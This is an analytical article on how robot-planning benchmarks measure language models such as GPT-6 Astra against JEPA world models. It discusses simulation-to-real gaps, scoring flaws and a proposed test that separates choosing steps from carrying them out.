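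The two approaches can also work together. *ThinkJEPA* combines a JEPA model, which processes every frame in detail, with a vision-language model, which processes fewer frames over a longer period. The combination predicted hand movements better than either model alone. Language would also let people state a goal more easily than by supplying a photo of the result, such as the medicine already in their hand.

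### Results so far

No published test has used the same robot and tasks for both approaches, so the figures below give only a rough comparison.

| | Learned world models | General language models |
|---|---|---|
| How people state the goal | Usually a photograph | Words |
| A longer task on a real robot | Pick up a cup and place it | Fetch medicine from a drawer and throw away a carton, using ready-made skills |
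| Success at placing an object | 60–70% (cup or box, HWM) | 95% (block in a bowl, GPT-6 Astra) |
| Time per decision | 16 seconds (V-JEPA 2) | 10 seconds (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Hardware for planning | One graphics card | A data centre |
| Robot training data | 62 to about 130 hours | Not disclosed |

Language models are clearly ahead on multistage tasks. They can use instructions such as "throw out the bad carton", and they already contain everyday knowledge, such as that medicine may be in a drawer. A JEPA planner that compares images lacks this knowledge unless someone adds it. LeCun's approach looks more efficient, because it achieved its results with small models and little robot data. Its smallest models are also getting faster. French Tech Journal reports that LeWorldModel, with about 15 million parameters, plans up to 48 times faster than larger world models.

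GPT-6 Astra has completed some physical tasks without a separately trained world model, but its failures suggest that one could help. A language model could choose the next block for the tower, and a world model could reject any path that would knock the tower down. Current world models may not be precise enough to do this. HWM failed mainly by misjudging depth and narrowly missing the object, and an error of a centimetre can topple a tower.

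## What benchmarks measure and what a better one would need

GPT-6 Astra plugged in a charger in all five attempts in simulation, but failed to insert a plug in all 11 attempts with real robot arms. Both results are from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Chinese AI company SenseTime. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 55% in simulation and as high as 24% on the real arms. Those ranges don't overlap, so the gap probably isn't due to chance.

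The conditions differed in other ways, though. In simulation, Astra first studied ten recorded demonstrations of the task, and it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. On the real arms it had no demonstrations, and a collision could end the attempt.

Large gaps between simulated and real results are common. *具身智能机器人沪上接受“大考”* (李 and 王, 2026) cites an industry report in which the same robot's success rate was up to 77 percentage points lower in real homes than in simulation.

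A perfect score can also be expensive. Astra filled a simulated pen holder in all five attempts, but each attempt took more than four hours of computing and cost roughly $55.

### What the tests supply

Physical planning tests differ in how much of the problem they solve for the system in advance. The table compares five of them. The last three rows describe the versions that Cai and colleagues ran, and a dash means they reported no human score.

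| Test | What the system receives | What it must do | Length | Scoring | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench (Blocksworld) | Full rules and starting state | Write a plan | 3–5 blocks | A program checks each action | 78% |
| LongAct Bench | Outlines of objects and their distances | Find and move objects in several rooms | About 9 goals | Goals met and whole jobs completed | 67% of jobs |
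| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Demonstrations, the order of skills, object positions | Move one arm | 9–16 skills | Whole chain completed, or share of it | – |
| RoboDojo | Ten demonstrations for most tasks | Move two arms | Varies | Full success and partial credit | – |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | Demonstrations and images with depth | Move a wheeled robot with two arms | Household jobs with many stages | Goal conditions met | Human demonstrations set the step limit |

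A test's length is a poor guide to how much planning it requires. LIBERO-Long++, a shorter benchmark related to LIBERO-Ultra-Long, has six tasks such as "soup, then cream cheese", in which an arm moves two items in a stated order, and six versions with the order reversed. Both orders work, so the arm doesn't have to move the soup before it can move the cream cheese. The real dependencies are small, such as having to grip the soup before carrying it.

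Reversing the order is still a good test of whether a system has memorised a routine. π0.5 completed 83% of the original tasks and none of the reversed ones. Astra completed 98% of the original tasks and 97% of the reversed ones, and all 120 episodes when given extra steps. It was clearly not replaying a fixed sequence. But the software gave it the order of the skills and the positions of the objects, so its perfect score is evidence that it can follow a plan but little evidence that it can make one.

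### Demonstrations and extra steps

Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on RoboDojo without demonstrations. Cai and colleagues repeated the benchmark with demonstrations, first with the standard step limit and then with up to ten times as many steps. They ran each task five times.

| Kind of task | No demonstrations, standard limit | Demonstrations, standard limit | Demonstrations, up to ten times the steps |
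|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | 8% | 20% | 90% |
| Precision | 4% | 15% | 88% |
| Memory | 39% | 70% | 97% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31% | 15% | 68% |

Astra had almost always knocked the tower over before, but with both kinds of help it built the tower in four out of five attempts. In its earlier failures on long tasks, the step limit often ended the attempt before Astra had enough chances to correct its movements, so those failures don't show that it was unable to finish the tasks.

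The open-ended tasks had no demonstrations of their own, so Astra studied recordings of other tasks. Under the standard limit, it then did about half as well as it had with no demonstrations. There were only 40 attempts, but the drop fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that examples can mislead Astra. Cai and colleagues also found that Astra's notes from demonstrations helped less as tasks became less similar to the recorded ones.

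Extra steps carry no penalty in a simulator that pauses while the model works. Under RoboDojo's standard limits, which allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement, Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. With the longer limit, the average rose to more than three and a half hours. On a real humanoid, deliberation took up about 90% of each run.

Real robots also break down. Two of the three plug attempts on one arm ended with a collision fault, and both attempts to have a wheeled robot collect flowers in a basket ended when its torso overheated. A limit on steps can make a system look worse than it is by cutting off a recovery. It can also make the system look too good, because it ignores how long it takes.

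### How the software changes the score

BEHAVIOR-1K contains 1,000 simulated household activities based on what people say they need done. Cai and colleagues ran Astra on 100 tasks from the benchmark's 2026 challenge. It completed 37%, while the best published system had completed 14.8%. Because Astra attempted each task only once, its true success rate is probably between 28% and 47%.

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the controls it is given. Astra's success rate was 1% when it had to specify the robot's joint angles, 36 percentage points lower than when it specified positions for the robot's hands. Its knowledge of housework was the same in both cases.

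The researchers also tried different software on RoboDojo, mostly with three attempts at each of its 42 tasks.

| Set-up | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| Astra names subgoals, π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% |
| Astra sets joint angles | 9.7% |
| Astra sets hand positions | 15.6% |
| The same, with a helper that plans | 19.4% |
| The same, with a helper that checks results | 24.7% |
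| Astra reviews π0.5's proposed movements, four at a time | 25.8% |
| Astra with demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Astra with demonstrations, reviewing π0.5's movements | 54.2% |

Each helper was an extra model call with a narrower job. The planning helper divided the task into subgoals and said how to tell when each was finished. On the long tasks, Astra succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts with this helper and 1 of 24 without it. This suggests that Astra did not fail for lack of subgoals, although 24 attempts are too few to reliably detect a modest improvement.

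Naming subgoals for π0.5 didn't help either, but reviewing its movements did. Someone who tested only the subgoal version might conclude that Astra's planning was worthless. Lei and colleagues had the same problem when they added a planner to standard π0.5.

Cai and colleagues cite the Embodied Agent Arena, which compared seven vision-language models on 1,000 cases from 32 benchmarks. Astra was very good at precise estimates and at locating points of contact, but not at coordinating sequences of actions towards a goal. This is nearly the reverse of the usual account, in which Astra can work out the steps but carries out the movements poorly. The two findings may both be right, because estimating where a handle is from an image is a different skill from pulling it. But the Arena result casts doubt on the claim that ordering the steps is always the easy part.

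### What the marker counts

A fixed check can fail to match the task's instruction. In one simulated task, the robot has to put three condiments in a box, but the check also requires the soy sauce and vinegar bottles to be standing upright, which the instruction never mentions. The vacuum cleaner in Ma and colleagues' tool test was a similar case.

A check can also be too lenient. BEHAVIOR-1K's bacon task ends in success as soon as its goal conditions hold, and they don't require the robot to turn the stove off. The simulator marks bacon as cooked once it has passed a certain temperature, so burnt bacon still counts as cooked.

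People can also disagree about what counts as success. Astra folded clothes with several real arms, but the researchers didn't agree on a common standard for success across laboratories. One arm succeeded in all three attempts, though the cloth was wrinkled and had uneven edges. Another succeeded in two of four, but without a common standard, these figures don't show which arm folded better.

Partial credit can hide a failure to finish the task. On RoboDojo's table-organising task, Astra averaged 45 points out of 100 under the standard limit without completing the task once. On a task about putting away a laptop and headphones, it averaged 40 points with the longer limit, again without a complete success, and used nearly 19 hours of computing per attempt. In one of those attempts, it stored the laptop and hung up the headphones, but then pulled the headphones off their stand when it went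 back to adjust an earcup.

The same thing happens on a navigation test where a robot must reach two to four places in order. With extra steps, Astra reached 63% of the individual places but completed only 29% of the routes, and the second figure matters more to someone who wants medicine brought from the kitchen. The two figures are consistent, since a robot with an independent 63% chance of reaching each place would complete 25% of three-place routes.

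Partial credit is more useful when it shows where attempts stop, as the stages in the Embodied First Exam do.

Some scenes also make the instruction unnecessary. If a table holds only one cup and one plate, a robot trained on such scenes may put the cup on the plate regardless of the instruction. Le Fil Robotique's *RoboFollow* (2026) describes a benchmark from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that uses scenes with several possible tasks, so a system has to use the instruction to choose among them.

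### When a failed grip is a failure of planning

Poor planning may explain some of the eleven failures to insert a plug, even though the written plan is obvious: pick it up, line it up with the socket and push. On one arm, Astra gripped the plug without checking whether it could be inserted from that position. LeCun would call that a planning failure, because predicting the result of the grip would have prevented it. On another arm, the pins and socket were barely visible to the cameras, so a person might have failed too.

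The robot's body can also hide good planning. When Astra had to put a flower in a vase with a single arm, its wrist camera couldn't see the vase's opening, and the flower ended up beside the vase. With two arms, Astra pointed the free arm's camera at the opening and then put the flower in. Moving the free arm only gave Astra the view it needed for the next step, and nobody had told it to do this. This is a small piece of real multistage planning, but a success rate would record only one failure and one success.

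A different problem with very hard tests is that a score of zero doesn't show why a model failed or how close it came to succeeding. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports on Robots' Last Exam, released on 28 November with ten real workplace scenes, such as making milk tea and working at a till. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on the manipulation part. Those scores show that neither model is ready to work in a tea shop, but not whether a model chose the wrong step or spilled the tea.

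### A home that doesn't wait

Cai and colleagues argue that making existing benchmarks harder won't fix them, because those benchmarks were designed for systems that learn from demonstrations. They propose tests that start from a person's need, supply no demonstrations and let time keep passing while the model computes. The Vals Robobench benchmark already keeps its simulated physics running during a model's delays.

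For "make breakfast", they sketch a score that depends on both the food and the time. Toast alone is worth 0.5, egg and toast 0.8, and egg, toast and coffee 1.0. The value of serving it is 1 up to 15 minutes, then falls steadily to 0 at 30 minutes. If the two numbers are multiplied, a full breakfast after 24 minutes is worth

1.0 × (30 − 24)/15 = 0.4

and toast after 10 minutes is worth 0.5. A robot that spends too long on a perfect plan can do worse than one that makes toast.

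The judge would also check for steps the instructions don't mention, such as closing the fridge within a minute and turning off an unused burner within two. It would watch the whole attempt, since the final state can look fine even when the attempt went badly.

The researchers built a simulated flat along these lines and had Astra control a two-armed robot in it. They describe five failures:

- While tidying a desk, the robot knocked things to the floor and pushed the monitor out of place with its elbow.
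- It opened the fridge to put milk away, moved on to some fruit and left the door open for nearly eight minutes.
- It opened the fridge for bacon, but the open door was between its free arm and the shelf. When it let go of the door to reach in, the door swung shut.
- It kept pushing a tap that it should have turned, and the sink overflowed.
- It correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but did so about 90 seconds too late, and the egg charred.

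The bacon attempt is the most relevant to LeCun's argument. "Open the fridge, take the bacon" is a correct plan in words, but the robot also had to choose where to stand before opening the door. Astra planned for the gripper and the handle but not for the rest of the robot's body. When the attempt failed, it repeated much the same movement without working out why. In the egg attempt, the decision was right and only the delay caused the failure.

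These are selected failures with no success rates, so they don't show how often Astra has such trouble. The proposed benchmark would also measure usefulness more than planning, because a robot could lose marks for slow computing, a weak gripper or poor judgement about breakfast. That is reasonable for someone who wants to buy a robot, but it won't show whether AI can plan.

### What a test of planning would need

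The test should use tasks in which one step makes another possible. Designers can check this by trying the steps in other orders. If most orders work, the task is a list of separate jobs. The mechanism should also be new, and the designers should keep it unpublished until after the test, since language models have been trained on descriptions of most ordinary kitchens.

A better benchmark should test choosing the steps separately from carrying them out. For example, a person could carry out the system's plan by remote control, following each step exactly, and the system could carry out a plan written by a person. Suppose a system succeeds 10% of the time alone, 80% when a person controls the movement, and 12% when a person writes the plan. Its main problem is movement. If it instead succeeded 15% of the time with a person controlling the movement and 70% with a person's plan, its main problem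 would be planning.

A better benchmark should make something go wrong partway through a task. At the Shanghai contest that 李 and 王 describe, the organisers shuffled the materials and introduced random equipment faults. Such surprises make it harder to succeed by replaying a routine. The contest's inspection event gave each robot 30 minutes to cross difficult ground, read meters and find faulty equipment. A time limit prevents a system from winning by endless retries.

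The test also needs a fair comparison. People should control the same robot through the same cameras, because a person using their own hands and eyes has a large advantage. The number of actions is worth recording as well as success. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels in the benchmark's unfamiliar puzzles, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. No comparable figure exists for kitchen tasks. To compare a machine with crows or cats, the machine and the animal should have similar amounts of practice. A fixed number of practice episodes, as in Artificial Analysis' test, would make this easier to arrange.

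### An example

In this invented task, a person asks a one-armed robot to fetch medicine from a drawer. The drawer's lock opens only while at least a kilogram rests on a plate beside it, as a card on the drawer explains. The kitchen contains an empty 300-gram jug, a tap, and a one-kilogram bag of flour in a cupboard behind a trolley.

The robot has only one arm, so it can't press the plate and pull the drawer at the same time. It could fill the jug and stand it on the plate, or move the trolley, open the cupboard and use the flour. Both plans work, so there is no single correct answer to match. But in either plan the robot has to put the weight on the plate before it opens the drawer, and the jug only works as a weight once the robot has filled it.

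Once the weight is in place, someone takes it away and the drawer locks again. The robot has to notice this and find another weight. It succeeds if the person has the medicine within 20 minutes, the tap is off and the floor is dry.

Researchers would run the same task in five versions:

| Version | Who carries out the steps | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan, with all the rules supplied | A checking program | Trouble ordering the steps |
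| Written plan from photographs | A checking program | Trouble seeing what is there and what it is for |
| Simulation with ready-made skills | The simulator | Trouble adjusting when the weight disappears |
| Real kitchen with a remote operator | A person, one stated step at a time | Trouble following a real scene |
| Real kitchen, robot alone | The system | Trouble with movement, if it passed the others |

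Someone who thinks a chatbot's written plan is enough would look at the top row, while LeCun would look at the bottom row because his definition includes the movements. If a system passes the top row and fails the bottom one, the rows between them would show where it goes wrong.

A smaller version could replace the jug with a stone and the medicine with meat, which would allow a comparison with New Caledonian crows.

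The test would be slow to run. Fifty attempts at one version, at 20 minutes each, could take almost 17 hours of robot time and would still leave an uncertainty of about 14 percentage points either way. The operator would also need strict instructions, because people naturally choose a good grip even when nobody has told them to. The lock would have to change for each new generation of models, because once descriptions of the weighted plate were on the internet, a model could recall that it should put a full jug on the plate instead of working that out.
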